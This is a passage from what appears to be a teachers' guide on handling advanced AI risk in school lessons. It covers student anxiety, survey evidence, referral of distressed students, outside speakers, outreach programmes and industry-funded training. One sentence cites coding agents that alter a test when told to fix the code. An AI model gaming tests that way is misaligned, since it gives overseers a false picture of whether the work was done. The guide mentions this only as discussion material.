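Some students have already changed their plans because of AI. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly out of fear of not living long enough to graduate, and that Adam Kaufman had left Harvard to work for an organisation that studies deceptive AI. Blair also went to work for an AI safety organisation, so neither had given up, and both had skills that an employer wanted straight away. Stories like these can still make leaving education look like the logical response to a high extinction estimate. We can't tell from two cases picked by a journalist how many students leave for this reason, or what happens to those who leave without a job.

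A teacher can answer the question without disputing the student's estimate. Suppose the student accepts Hubinger's figure of just over 10% within ten years. That leaves an almost 90% chance that AI won't have killed everyone by the time the student is twenty-five, and in that case they'll need to earn a living and understand the world they live in. Even a student who put the risk at 70% would have a 30% chance of needing to do both. Giving up on school doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely, and it leaves the student worse off if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

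A clever student will notice that the case for studying hard gets weaker as an AI catastrophe becomes more likely, because it makes less sense to be miserable now for the sake of a future that may not come. This is a good reason to see friends, play music and choose at least some subjects for their own sake, rather than spend one's teenage years only preparing for adulthood. It isn't much of a reason to fail exams, because failing them is hard to undo if the student turns out to be wrong about AI, while a student who stays at school can still change plans if the evidence gets worse.

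Often the student, like many of dvd's undergraduates, is worried about work rather than extinction, and arithmetic about survival won't help. No one can tell a fifteen-year-old which jobs will exist in 2040, so a teacher who says "learn to code and you'll be fine" is offering another false reassurance. It's more honest to say that the forecasts conflict, that keeping several options open is sensible, and that reading closely, reasoning with numbers and judging whether an answer is right will be useful skills even if AI supplies most of the answers.

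Teachers can tell students who want to work on AI risk that the field needs lawyers, biologists and people who understand politics, as well as programmers. Students don't have to choose a career at fifteen. One who drops every other subject for machine learning is relying on a single forecast, and might do better to keep exploring for a few more years.

### Whether action lessons recruit activists

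Parents may object that a lesson on "what you can do about AI" is really a lesson in campaigning for a pause. This is a serious complaint, because several of the climate studies count protest as a good result. In Finnegan's study, for instance, distress was associated with protest among students, and a teacher who wanted more protesters could take that as a reason to upset the class.

Action competence offers a partial answer, since it was developed to avoid having adults choose the action in advance. An AI lesson based on it would teach skills that students can use whatever their view. Students can learn how a bill becomes law and write to a representative whether they think a pause is urgent, think it would be a disaster, or want the government to worry about deepfakes first. Those who don't want to send anything can analyse someone else's letter. Any marks should be for reasoning, never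 for taking action or for the side a student took.

A list of actions can be biased. If a teacher offers five ways to slow AI down and none to support it, students will notice which view they are expected to hold. A useful check is whether a sceptic in the class could complete every task without pretending to be worried.

The other objection is that action lessons make children responsible for a problem that adults caused and should solve. Some of the New Zealand students felt this strongly. One said they had no money to influence companies by what they bought, and added, "we actually can't vote". Thompson and colleagues found benefits in collective action, but still say that young people should not carry the burden of the social and political action that climate change requires.

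Teachers should tell students that adults with far more power are responsible for how AI turns out, that some of them are working on it, and that taking a break from the subject won't make anyone less safe. Saying nothing about action would be no kinder, because students would hear about the danger and have to guess whether anyone was doing anything about it. Inviting students to help is very different from giving them a duty, provided they can decline without losing marks or the teacher's good opinion. Telling them "Somebody has to save the world, and it's going to be your generation" gives them a duty, however inspiring it sounds in an assembly.

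## Responding to anxiety in a class

Some students will leave a lesson on advanced AI risk worried, however carefully the teacher words it. That's a reasonable response to learning that some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and most of these students won't need help. A few may become so frightened that they can't sleep or concentrate, and they will need help. It is hard to notice those few without treating the rest of the class as if they need help too.

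### Ordinary worry and disruptive distress

A student's worry about AI is ordinary unless it keeps getting in the way of sleeping, working or enjoying time with friends, in which case it needs attention. Jo (2026) uses much the same test in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review from South Korea. Because AI anxiety isn't a recognised diagnosis, Jo advises clinicians to ask about its consequences, such as worse schoolwork, poor sleep, withdrawal from other people and suicidal thoughts.

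A student's bleak opinion about AI is a poor guide to how they are coping. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may be less distressed than someone who puts it at 1%. *It should not only be technical education* surveyed 157 students of sustainability at universities in Sweden, Poland and Finland. Most (63%) said their feelings about the climate both motivated and drained them, and only 9% found those feelings purely stressful. One student whose worry was always high told an interviewer, "It is not that I'm lying awake every night." The participants were volunteers who had chosen to study sustainability, so teenagers in a compulsory lesson may find worry less motivating.

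Worry can also help people learn. *Facing Anxiety in Climate Change Education* (Ojala, 2016) cites research in which anxiety made people stop, pay attention and look for more information. A teacher who tried to remove all worry from a lesson on AI would probably have to leave out some of the facts.

### How many young people think humanity is doomed

No survey of AI anxiety is comparable to the climate survey reported in *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021), which covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% thought the future was frightening, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. The most quoted result, which appears in Psychology for Safe Climate's *Global Survey of Climate Anxiety in Young People*, is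 that 56% thought humanity was doomed.

More than half of the young people surveyed agreed that humanity is doomed, but the question was too blunt to show whether they were fatalistic. Ritchie reproduces it in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*: "Does climate change make you think that", followed by a list that included "Humanity is doomed". Someone could agree because they expected extinction, because they expected a hard century, or because they were furious with their government, without believing that nothing would help. The question about daily life was also broad. It covered sleep, school, relationships and having fun, and harm to any one of them was enough for a yes.

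The survey also reached only people who were online and willing to fill in questionnaires, because the survey company Kantar sent out the invitations over the internet. In poorer countries especially, these people may differ a lot from others their age. Hickman and colleagues disclose that Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the survey. None of this makes the worry unreal, but a teacher shouldn't assume that 56% of a class of fourteen-year-olds think humanity is doomed.

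Later surveys confirm that worry is common but differ on how much harm it does. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of young Americans were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. In *Canadian adolescents' perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health*, 36% reported an effect on their mental health, less than half the figure from another survey of Canadians aged 16 to 25. *Scoping review* notes that researchers define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, which may partly explain the differences.

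Two other studies are more reassuring. *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* used a nationally representative sample of 1,006 young Dutch adults, whose median score was 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for anxiety in general. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91% of participants were worried about the effects of climate change. But "scared", "hopeless" and "depressed" were the emotions they reported least, and their distress hardly changed over a year.

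The climate surveys suggest that a class may contain many worried students but few whose worry has taken over their lives. The proportions could be quite different for AI. Young people have heard about climate change for years, while many first heard the extinction warnings about AI in September 2026, and it isn't clear whether their fear will fade when the news coverage does.

### What clinicians and interviewers have found about AI

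Jo divides AI anxiety into five overlapping categories: falling behind, losing one's job or role, being at the mercy of systems nobody can explain, losing what makes humans distinct, and catastrophe. The last category covers fear that AI threatens human survival or the safety of future society. According to Jo, people can develop this fear without any bad experience of AI, through imagined scenarios, media stories, public debates and warnings from prominent experts. A lesson on advanced AI risk may include all four of these sources.

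The categories help a teacher work out what a student means by "AI scares me", but they come from Jo's reading of other research, and nobody has counted how many teenagers belong in each. The treatments Jo suggests, including cognitive behavioural therapy, help with other kinds of anxiety, but few studies have tested them on anxiety about AI.

Teachers should be careful about borrowing from this advice. Jo wants patients to see AI as one of many tools they can understand and manage, rather than as an uncontrollable threat. This may help someone who is afraid of using a chatbot at work, but experts disagree about whether very capable AI would stay a controllable tool. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, so a therapist can't correct a student's "overestimate" of it, but they can still help the student notice the difference between "this might happen" and "this will happen".

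Students can feel strong despair about the future. For *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (2024), Selim, Basu and colleagues interviewed 23 postgraduates who used ChatGPT. Eleven expressed angst or pessimism about the future, though none of the planned questions mentioned extinction or the future of humanity. One said, "We are doomed." Another had no hope for humanity and added, "I normally don't say it to others."

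All 23 were paid volunteers from one campus, so we can't use 11 out of 23 to estimate how common such despair is. The same people could also sound very different within a few minutes. The student who wondered whether this was "the end for humanity" also said that ChatGPT made them feel excited, as if the future had already arrived. Much of the gloom was about people losing their skills and purpose rather than about AI killing them. A teacher who hears one despairing remark should therefore ask about it before deciding what it means.

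Therapists also report more of these conversations since the warnings. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears fears about AI at work. Neither Silicon Valley residents nor people in therapy are typical of the general population.

### The survey in which 96% feared death

The figures in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* don't measure how common existential anxiety about AI is, though they seem to show that almost everyone has it. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in 2023. They reported that 96% feared death, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% felt anxious about meaninglessness "in the context of rapid AI advancements", and they warned of a "psychiatric pandemic".

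The sample came from an online form that the researchers shared on social media, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to open it. The bigger problem is the questionnaire, which was a general test of existential anxiety with 13 yes-or-no statements, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." The researchers only added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement, so people who were anxious about death for any reason could still say yes.

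Nearly half of the participants weren't aware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. Their average score was 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 of those who had tried it. If the test had measured fear of AI, people who had barely heard of AI would probably have scored lower.

The counting method pushed the figures still higher. Most of the fears had two statements, one worded in reverse. For emptiness, the reversed statement was "I never think about emptiness", so anyone who admitted thinking about it now and then gave the anxious answer. People also seem to have been counted as having a fear if they gave just one anxious answer out of two, because every published total is higher than the number who gave the anxious answer to either statement alone. If that was the rule, subtraction shows how many people gave both anxious answers.

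| Fear | At least one anxious answer | Both answers anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 96% | 56% |
| Condemnation | 93% | 71% |
| Meaninglessness | 93% | 70% |
| Guilt | 88% | 60% |
| Emptiness | 79% | 30% |

Even the lower figures are doubtful. Taken at face value, the published answers mean that 82% of participants said no to "I know life has meaning". It seems more likely that the added words confused people or that there was a scoring error.

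A school could easily repeat these mistakes by sending students a form that asks, "Because of AI, do you ever think about death?" The percentage answering yes among those who replied would be frightening, but the school still wouldn't know which students needed help.

### Three types of coping

Psychologists describe three ways of coping with a threat, which *Children's Coping in Disasters* applies to worry about the climate. Problem-focused coping means acting on the threat or finding out more about it. A student frightened by a video about AI might look up what the researcher in it really said, then write to a politician. Emotion-focused coping means dealing with the feeling, for example by turning off AI news in the evening, going for a run or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. Meaning-focused coping means accepting that the threat may be real while finding reasons for hope or purpose.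 A student might think, "This could go badly, but people are working on it, and my friends and my music matter anyway."

Ojala compared these three ways of coping in a 2012 study of about 300 Swedish 12-year-olds. Children who used more problem-focused coping did more for the environment but were also more likely to feel low in everyday life. Those who used more meaning-focused coping also did more, and they tended to be happier. Children who played the problem down did less. The survey can't show whether the coping caused any of this, since cheerful children may find it easier to see meaning in things. But the results are a reason not to give every worried student a task. Nobody has a known solution to loss of control over AI, so a student who copes only by trying to solve the problem may never feel that they have done enough.

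Avoidance isn't always a bad sign. Hill-Harding (2026), in *Exploring climate change-related emotional experiences in Scottish students and the British public*, analysed how 823 students at the University of Glasgow described coping with climate change. Many avoided the subject because they cared about it. One avid news reader had to limit climate stories to keep from feeling overwhelmed. Others did something constructive, or looked for support and meaning. After reading bad news, some students deliberately read about responses to it straight away, and said this gave them hope.

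Hill-Harding calls the fourth pattern "doomist thinking and behaviour". Some of these students had given up, including one who had gone back to eating meat because nothing seemed likely to change. Others smoked or binged on food to calm themselves, and a few wrote that they would rather die than see what was coming. Hill-Harding suggests that people may turn to doomist coping after other methods have failed. That's plausible, but the order is a guess because each student answered only once.

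The Glasgow students were volunteers, nearly three-quarters of them women, and probably cared more about the climate than most students do. Even so, only 2.6% had ever sought professional help for their feelings about it, while 12.5% said they would like to in future. Fatalism seems to vary a lot between places. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* reports that children in the Galápagos Islands often expressed it, whereas an older Swedish survey rarely found it.

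Students learning about AI risk can use the same words to express different kinds of coping. A student who says "There's no point thinking about it" may be taking a sensible break, may have lost hope, or may be thinking about suicide.

### When schools taught wellbeing to everyone

Trials of wellbeing lessons give teachers reason to be cautious about having the whole class discuss how AI makes them feel, even if some students are hiding their distress.

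The largest trial was MYRIAD, which Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported in 2022. It involved more than 8,000 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, at 85 British schools. Half the schools taught mindfulness, which trains people to notice their thoughts and feelings without reacting to them straight away. The others carried on with their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the mindfulness course had not reduced pupils' risk of depression or improved their wellbeing. Pupils already at higher risk of mental health problems did slightly worse with mindfulness than with the usual teaching.

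WISE Teens, an Australian programme of eight weekly lessons, had more worrying results. It taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have great difficulty managing their emotions. Lauren Harvey and colleagues (2023) compared it with ordinary classes among 1,071 young teenagers. Straight after the programme, participants reported more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents. Most of the differences faded within months, but relationships with parents remained worse.

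In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed a possible explanation, which they call the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Teaching people about mental health may help some of them recognise a real problem, but it may also lead others to see ordinary distress as a disorder and act accordingly, for instance by avoiding whatever upsets them, which makes the distress worse. Foulkes and Andrews presented this as an idea to test, and it doesn't explain every result. A 2021 review of 118 trials by Aliza Werner-Seidler and colleagues found that school programmes reduced depression and anxiety slightly on average. For depression, programmes for students at higher risk worked better than those for all students.

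None of these programmes was about AI, and they lasted for weeks. A single sentence such as "some people find this worrying" is very unlikely to do similar harm. A lesson is more like these programmes if it asks every student to search for feelings about extinction and share them, as one 1980s nuclear unit did. A student who felt fine might reasonably conclude that they ought to be upset.

Talking about feelings with the whole class has some merit. Ojala recommends giving students time to put their worries into words, because the worries reveal what they value. Swedish and English students also reported more hope when they thought their teachers accepted negative feelings. But Ojala warns against "therapeutic education", which treats bad feelings as a personal failing and tries to replace them with the right ones. A teacher can accept the feelings a student brings up without asking every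 student to share some.

The best compromise is probably for teachers to tell the whole class that it is normal to worry and normal not to, then respond individually to anyone who shows distress. This may miss quiet students, like the postgraduate who never told anyone, so every student also needs a private way to ask for help.

### Before, during and after the lesson

About a week before the lesson, the teacher should tell the school's counsellor or pastoral staff what it will cover and ask whether any student needs particular care, perhaps because of a recent death in the family or a history of severe anxiety. Those students can hear about the topic beforehand and decide with an adult whether to attend. The lesson shouldn't be the last one before a weekend or holiday, when staff won't be around to notice a reaction.

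Students should know the topic in advance, but teachers don't need to warn them that it will upset them. In a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments on content warnings, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand and didn't make the material less upsetting. It's enough to say, "Next week we're looking at why some researchers think AI could be extremely dangerous and why others disagree. If you'd rather talk to me about it first, come and find me."

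During the lesson, the teacher can mention once that people react differently to the topic, then keep the discussion on the arguments. Students should be able to leave for a few minutes without explaining why. The teacher should watch for anyone who goes unusually quiet, cries or can't stop asking whether it will really happen. Loud jokes about robots can also hide fear, so the teacher can talk briefly with the student afterwards.

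The lesson should end early enough for students to do an ordinary activity before they leave. Each student can then fill in a slip with one thing they learned and one question they still have. The slip also has a box to tick if they'd like to talk to someone. Because everyone hands in a slip, classmates can't tell who has asked for help. The teacher must read the slips the same day, since a student who ticks the box and hears nothing may not ask again.

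Over the next two weeks, the teacher should check on anyone who seemed upset. Whatever the student believes about AI, it's useful to follow Jo's advice to choose a few reliable sources, limit the time spent checking them, and avoid searching for AI news before bed or when anxious. Jo also warns that chatbots may replace human support for vulnerable people. A frightened student might well ask a chatbot late at night whether AI will kill them, so it's worth asking who else they have talked to.

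### "We are all going to die"

Sooner or later a student will say this in front of the class. It may be a joke, a sincere forecast or a cry for help, and the teacher has only a few seconds to respond. A short, calm answer that corrects the certainty and invites a reason works for the first two:

> "Some people who build AI do think that could happen, and other experts think it's very unlikely. Nobody knows that it will. What have you heard that makes you so sure?"

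If the student answers with an argument, the class can discuss it. If they look upset or can't answer, the teacher should move the discussion on and speak to them alone as soon as possible:

> "You sounded worried earlier, and that's understandable. You don't have to work out the future of AI tonight. Has it been keeping you awake or making it hard to do normal things?"

This reply accepts the feeling without confirming the forecast, and the question at the end helps the teacher tell worry from disruptive distress. The following answers do neither:

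> "Nobody is going to die. Now, back to the worksheet."

> "I know. I've got kids, and I can't sleep for thinking about it either."

The teacher who gives the first answer can't know that it's true, and the student learns not to bring up the subject again. The second answer is sincere and may feel supportive, but it implies that the forecast is correct and leaves a frightened student to look after the teacher. A teacher who is also frightened should talk to a colleague before teaching the topic.

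### When to refer a student

The table is a rule of thumb, since nobody has tested a referral guide for AI anxiety. The school's own safeguarding rules come first.

| What the teacher notices | What to do |
|---|---|
| The student is worried or asks many questions but is sleeping, working and seeing friends. | Answer the questions. No referral is necessary. |
| The student has had a few bad nights or keeps checking AI news. | Talk privately, suggest a break from the news and check again within a week. |
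| For about two weeks, the student has slept badly, missed work or avoided friends. | Refer them to the counsellor or pastoral staff, and involve parents as school policy requires. |
| The student has panic attacks or has nearly stopped eating or coming to school. | Refer them now, without waiting two weeks. |
| The student believes that an AI is watching them personally or sending them secret messages. | Refer them the same day. |
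| The student mentions self-harm or suicide, or says there is no point in being alive. | Stay with them and contact the safeguarding lead immediately. Call emergency services if they are in immediate danger. |

A student who talks about everyone dying may be talking about their own death, as some of the Glasgow students were. A teacher who suspects this should ask plainly, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no sign that asking about suicide made people more suicidal, though many adults fear that the question will plant the idea. The teacher should never promise to keep the answer secret.

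Believing that AI may cause extinction isn't a symptom. A counsellor who has never heard of Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, might mistake a student's accurate quotation of his "more than 10%" estimate for a delusion. Counsellors may also feel out of their depth. In *There's no helpline*, a study of services for young people distressed about the climate, some described the subject as "an unknown land". But a counsellor can help a student sleep without having a view on superintelligence. The teacher can send a few lines with the referral on what the class learned and how the student has changed since.

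## Outside speakers, funded materials and outreach programmes

Teachers who feel unsure about advanced AI risk may want to invite someone who knows more, or to use a ready-made lesson. Most people who offer talks or lessons have an aim of their own, such as pausing AI development, recruiting safety researchers or getting more schools to use AI products. They can still be useful, since a worried researcher can explain the worry better than a teacher can. But the teacher has to plan the rest of the unit to cover what the visitor leaves out.

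### What an hour with an advocate did

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard. He made the case for worry in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

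Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from bands such as 40–60% and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

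Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject.

| Prior familiarity, by their own account | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had similar estimates beforehand, so they diverged during the event. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". People with a little familiarity gained most, at 0.80.

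Kestin and Soares interpret the extra confidence as greater clarity. They may be partly right, because someone who hears a serious argument about a question they had never considered has a reason to move off "pure guess". But a newcomer who understood how widely AI researchers' estimates vary would have good reason to be unsure of any number.

The gain in confidence is a warning sign for teachers even if Soares is right about the danger, because a persuasive sceptic given the same hour might have made the same people just as confident in the opposite view. Confidence that depends on who spoke first doesn't help students judge who is right, and it may make them less willing to listen to the next speaker. A student who becomes sure that extinction is likely may also find it harder to believe that anyone can prevent it.

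The study can't show how a school class would react. Of the 89 respondents, only four were undergraduates, nine were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 13 were retired. There was no comparison talk and no follow-up survey a month later. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the change. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, although the paper does report the awkward result for experts. Still, teenagers usually know less than this audience did and would be listening to someone their teacher had chosen, so they are unlikely to be much harder to persuade.

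The publicity for Nate Soares's book talk was gloomier than Soares himself. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) used the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares complained that many people misread the title as a claim that humanity is doomed, and pointed out that it "starts with 'If.'" Students who saw only the poster would miss that condition, so a school should write its own notice.

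Some of Soares's examples are also more useful to a class than others. He began by asking people to imagine scientists breeding intelligent "razor crabs" to run factories and weapons. The crabs illustrate how developers train AI without designing its inner workings, but animals have drives of their own, and sceptics doubt that AI will. His example of coding agents that alter a test when told to fix the code works better, because students can look for real cases and argue about what they mean.

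### A three-minute article

Campaigners have also tried short readings. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. About 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

This pilot is much weaker evidence than the Harvard survey, although Wilson concludes from it that public opinion is easy to influence. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Wilson did not ask participants for their opinions before the reading, so they had to judge how much their own views had changed, and they could easily guess which answer the text was meant to produce. There was no control group that read an unrelated text. Wilson also cites a "moderate" effect size as proof that the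 readings worked, but that statistic measures how much the effects of the four texts differed, and those differences could be due to chance.

A story about gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of instrumental convergence scored lowest. Even if that pattern is real and campaigners should therefore use the story, teachers should still use the explanation, because students need to understand the argument before they can decide whether it should worry them.

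### A course built on visiting experts

Inviting many outside speakers can limit the influence of any one of them. In early 2024, several dozen undergraduates and graduate students at the University of Chicago took a course called "Are We Doomed?", which Galchen described in The New Yorker. The class met for about three hours a week, and each week a guest expert lectured and took questions on a danger such as nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, misinformation or AI. Two professors, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the computational scientist and sociologist James Evans, taught the course throughout. The reading and viewing ranged from a United Nations climate report to *Dr. Strangelove*, *Wall-E* and a comic book about germ warfare.

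Geoffrey Hinton gave the AI lecture by video. When a student asked how well AI safeguards work, Hinton, then 76, replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." Asked which careers AI would eliminate, he said this was the first thing that had made it good to be old. He recommended plumbing, and the students laughed.

These are good jokes, and gallows humour may be how Hinton lives with the subject. But the student had asked a real question about safeguards and deserved an answer. Galchen thought Hinton seemed certain that everything would go terribly wrong, yet Axios reports that he puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. A fourteen-year-old wouldn't know about that estimate and might hear that people their age have no future. Permanent teachers help here because they can return to the question the following week and explain what safeguards exist.

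A school could copy the structure in three or four lessons, with students reading beforehand so that they can challenge the guest. It should change the topics, though, because a course on a different catastrophe every week may leave students gloomy even if each guest is fair. At least one visitor should be someone who thinks the danger from AI is small or who works on reducing it. Galchen's account doesn't report any test of what the Chicago students believed or felt at the end, and they had chosen a course with "doomed" in its name, so school students may respond differently.

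### Programmes for selected teenagers

Some students will want more than a school can offer. Several organisations run outreach programmes outside school, in the form of talks, courses, camps or fellowships for young people. Two of the best known, Leaf and Non-Trivial, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both programmes now operate under the same charity.

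Leaf runs five-week online courses on mathematics and ethics, biology, policy and AI. For its winter 2026 courses, it chose 368 teenagers from 3,901 applicants, using puzzle tests and questions about making an impact. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that 87% earned a certificate, which required at least 25 hours of work. Parents pay on a sliding scale, and about 40% of families paid nothing.

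Leaf lists 59 lessons for the AI course. They cover bias and deepfakes as well as extinction, and include "Where the experts stand", "Can't we just unplug dangerous AI?" and a lesson on the debate about a pause. Much of the last two weeks is about what participants can do, including degrees and careers that would help reduce the risks. A student who has decided by then that extinction is very unlikely might feel that the rest of the course is not meant for them.

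Non-Trivial pays students to carry out projects. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* announced an eight-week online programme for people aged 14 to 20, with a $500 scholarship for each participant and up to $30,000 in prizes. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which in 2023 recommended a grant of about $1.26 million as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community" of people who try to reduce global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025) records a final grant of $916,374 over two years.

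The published results are mostly participants' own ratings, which are high. In Leaf's winter courses, 82.5% said their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. This doesn't measure whether their reasoning improved, and people who apply to such a course are probably looking for new ideas. Leaf has run one stronger test, which compared teenagers it had accepted to a 2023 residential programme with those it had narrowly rejected, three months after the programme. The benefits were smaller than Leaf had hoped, and it stopped giving priority to residential programmes. After the 2022 residential, there were also anecdotal signs that some participants felt overwhelmed. Non-Trivial's early 2026 feedback forms contained no reports of harm from its content, but about a fifth of those it accepted didn't finish, and they may have been the least likely to fill in a form.

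Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, aged 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure on the use of algorithms in the justice system. In an older description of its work, the group, then called Encode Justice, called itself a youth movement with about 1,000 members and more than 50 chapters, and said its workshops, based on its own curriculum, had reached over 20,000 students. Encode now describes itself as "a small advocacy team" and lists the AI laws it helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois. It takes money from foundations, including the Future of Life Institute, but not from corporations or executives at top AI companies.

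Revanur told Qureshi in May 2026 that Encode had moved to building political coalitions because volunteer students' energy had been hard to turn into results. A teacher who invites Encode because they remember its student workshops would now be inviting professional lobbyists. Revanur also warned would-be advocates that politics rewards persuasion while AI safety research rewards careful analysis, and that getting better at one tends to make people worse at the other. Teachers could ask any speaker, including one from a company, whether their job is persuasion or analysis.

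### Teaching paid for by AI companies

AI companies spend far more on schools than the funders of these programmes do, and they mostly reach students through teachers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a $23 million National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. According to CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*, Microsoft would give $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million over five years, with $500,000 from Anthropic in the first year. OpenAI says the academy aims to equip 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States, to use AI and help shape how schools use and teach it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave the largest union, the National Education Association, a $325,000 grant.

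Industry-funded AI education may benefit the companies rather than teachers, a worry Route Fifty raised in the headline *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025). Classrooms are valuable to the companies. Share My Lesson's *Big Tech Goes to School* cites a forecast that the market for AI in education will grow from $730 million in 2026 to $18.5 billion in 2036. Industry money is also hard to avoid. In The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, a vice president of the Computer Science Teachers Association argues that industry probably shouldn't drive what schools teach, but the association's biggest donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

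The union appears to have stayed independent of the companies that fund its academy. In May 2026, less than a year after the academy's launch, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students, as Sparks (2026) reports. In September Microsoft accepted legally binding standards on privacy and oversight, according to Education Week (2026), and AFT (2026) announced a similar agreement with Anthropic in November. *Big Tech Goes to School*, which appeared on the union's lesson-sharing site, has students discuss who should decide how AI enters the classroom.

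These agreements cover the products schools use. A chatbot could meet every privacy standard while the training that comes with it leaves out the dispute about extinction risk from AI.

### Do safety groups recruit and companies reassure?

The charge that safety groups recruit is largely true of the programmes for teenagers, and the groups are open about it to funders and supporters. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, written for the effective altruism community, lists "ecosystem onramping" among the programme's results. Leaf's application process produced roughly 7,000 newsletter subscriptions, nearly two per applicant, for six partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. Schools see a different description. In a flyer on an English school's website, Leaf (2026) promises seminars with student mentors from leading universities and help with college and job searches. The flyer mentions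 scholarships and fellowships but no newsletters. *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, an entry in STEM Learning's British schools directory, tells students that the course can boost their university applications.

The programmes can reasonably reply that students apply voluntarily, that most of Leaf's courses aren't about AI, and that engineering firms and medical schools also use outreach to attract talented teenagers. If the danger is real, helping capable people to work on it is a public service. Some groups also explicitly try not to tell people what to think. AI Safety USC, a university group, says it wants participants to develop their own views instead of deferring to others, and to have the resources to go further in the field.

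This is a good defence of an optional course but a weak reason to make its materials a class's only lesson on the subject. A school can post Leaf's flyer beside those for other summer courses, tell families who funds Leaf and what it hopes participants will do next, and teach the dispute separately.

There is less evidence that companies reassure people about AI risk. Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, has publicly warned of catastrophe, helps pay for the academy. The more likely problem is that the training leaves out the risks. A teacher who spends a day learning to plan lessons with a chatbot may come away thinking of AI as an office tool, without hearing any argument that future systems will stay that way. The academy's supporters can answer that teachers asked for practical help and that the union, which takes an "agnostic" approach to different companies' tools, is in charge. That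 is a fair defence of training in how to use AI, but schools shouldn't count the training as a source on advanced AI risk.

### Campaigners' advice on talking about AI risk

Campaign groups publish advice for supporters, and some of it would improve a lesson. *How to discuss AI Risks*, from the Center for AI Safety, advises people to avoid jargon, listen, admit uncertainty and offer some hope. *Talking to friends and the public*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, also recommends plain language and humility. The problem is that this advice is meant to help supporters persuade the listener.

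| Advice to campaigners | What to change for a class |
|---|---|
| Listen first, because other people's worries can be "natural entry points" to sharing your own view | Listen to find out what students think, and accept that some will still disagree at the end |
| Quote company heads and famous scientists who are worried | Quote informed sceptics too, and explain each person's reasons |
| When someone is sceptical, acknowledge the point and "bridge" to your core messages | Stay on the student's objection and test it |
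| Explain that there is "a good chance" people won't be able to control very capable AI | Present this as something experts dispute |
| Present the problem as solvable, with policy proposals and technical solutions available | Say that some proposals exist but nobody has a proven way to control superintelligence |
| End with concrete next steps, such as writing to representatives | Let students choose any position, or choose to do nothing |

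Teachers should watch most carefully for bridging. ControlAI suggests answering someone who doubts the risk by saying that company heads, who know the technology best, are worried about it. A student who thinks AI has no aims of its own would learn that important people disagree with them, but not why. Company speakers can also bridge from a question about extinction to the benefits of AI tutoring. If a visitor does this, the teacher can politely repeat the question.

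### Before accepting a speaker or resource

The checklist below is based on judgement, since nobody has tested one for this subject. Schools should also carry out their usual safeguarding checks and meet any legal duty of political impartiality.

| Ask | Accept if |
|---|---|
| Who pays for this, and what would they like students to do afterwards? | The answer is clear and you can share it with students and parents. |
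| Which informed view is missing? | Another speaker, text or lesson in the same unit will present it properly. |
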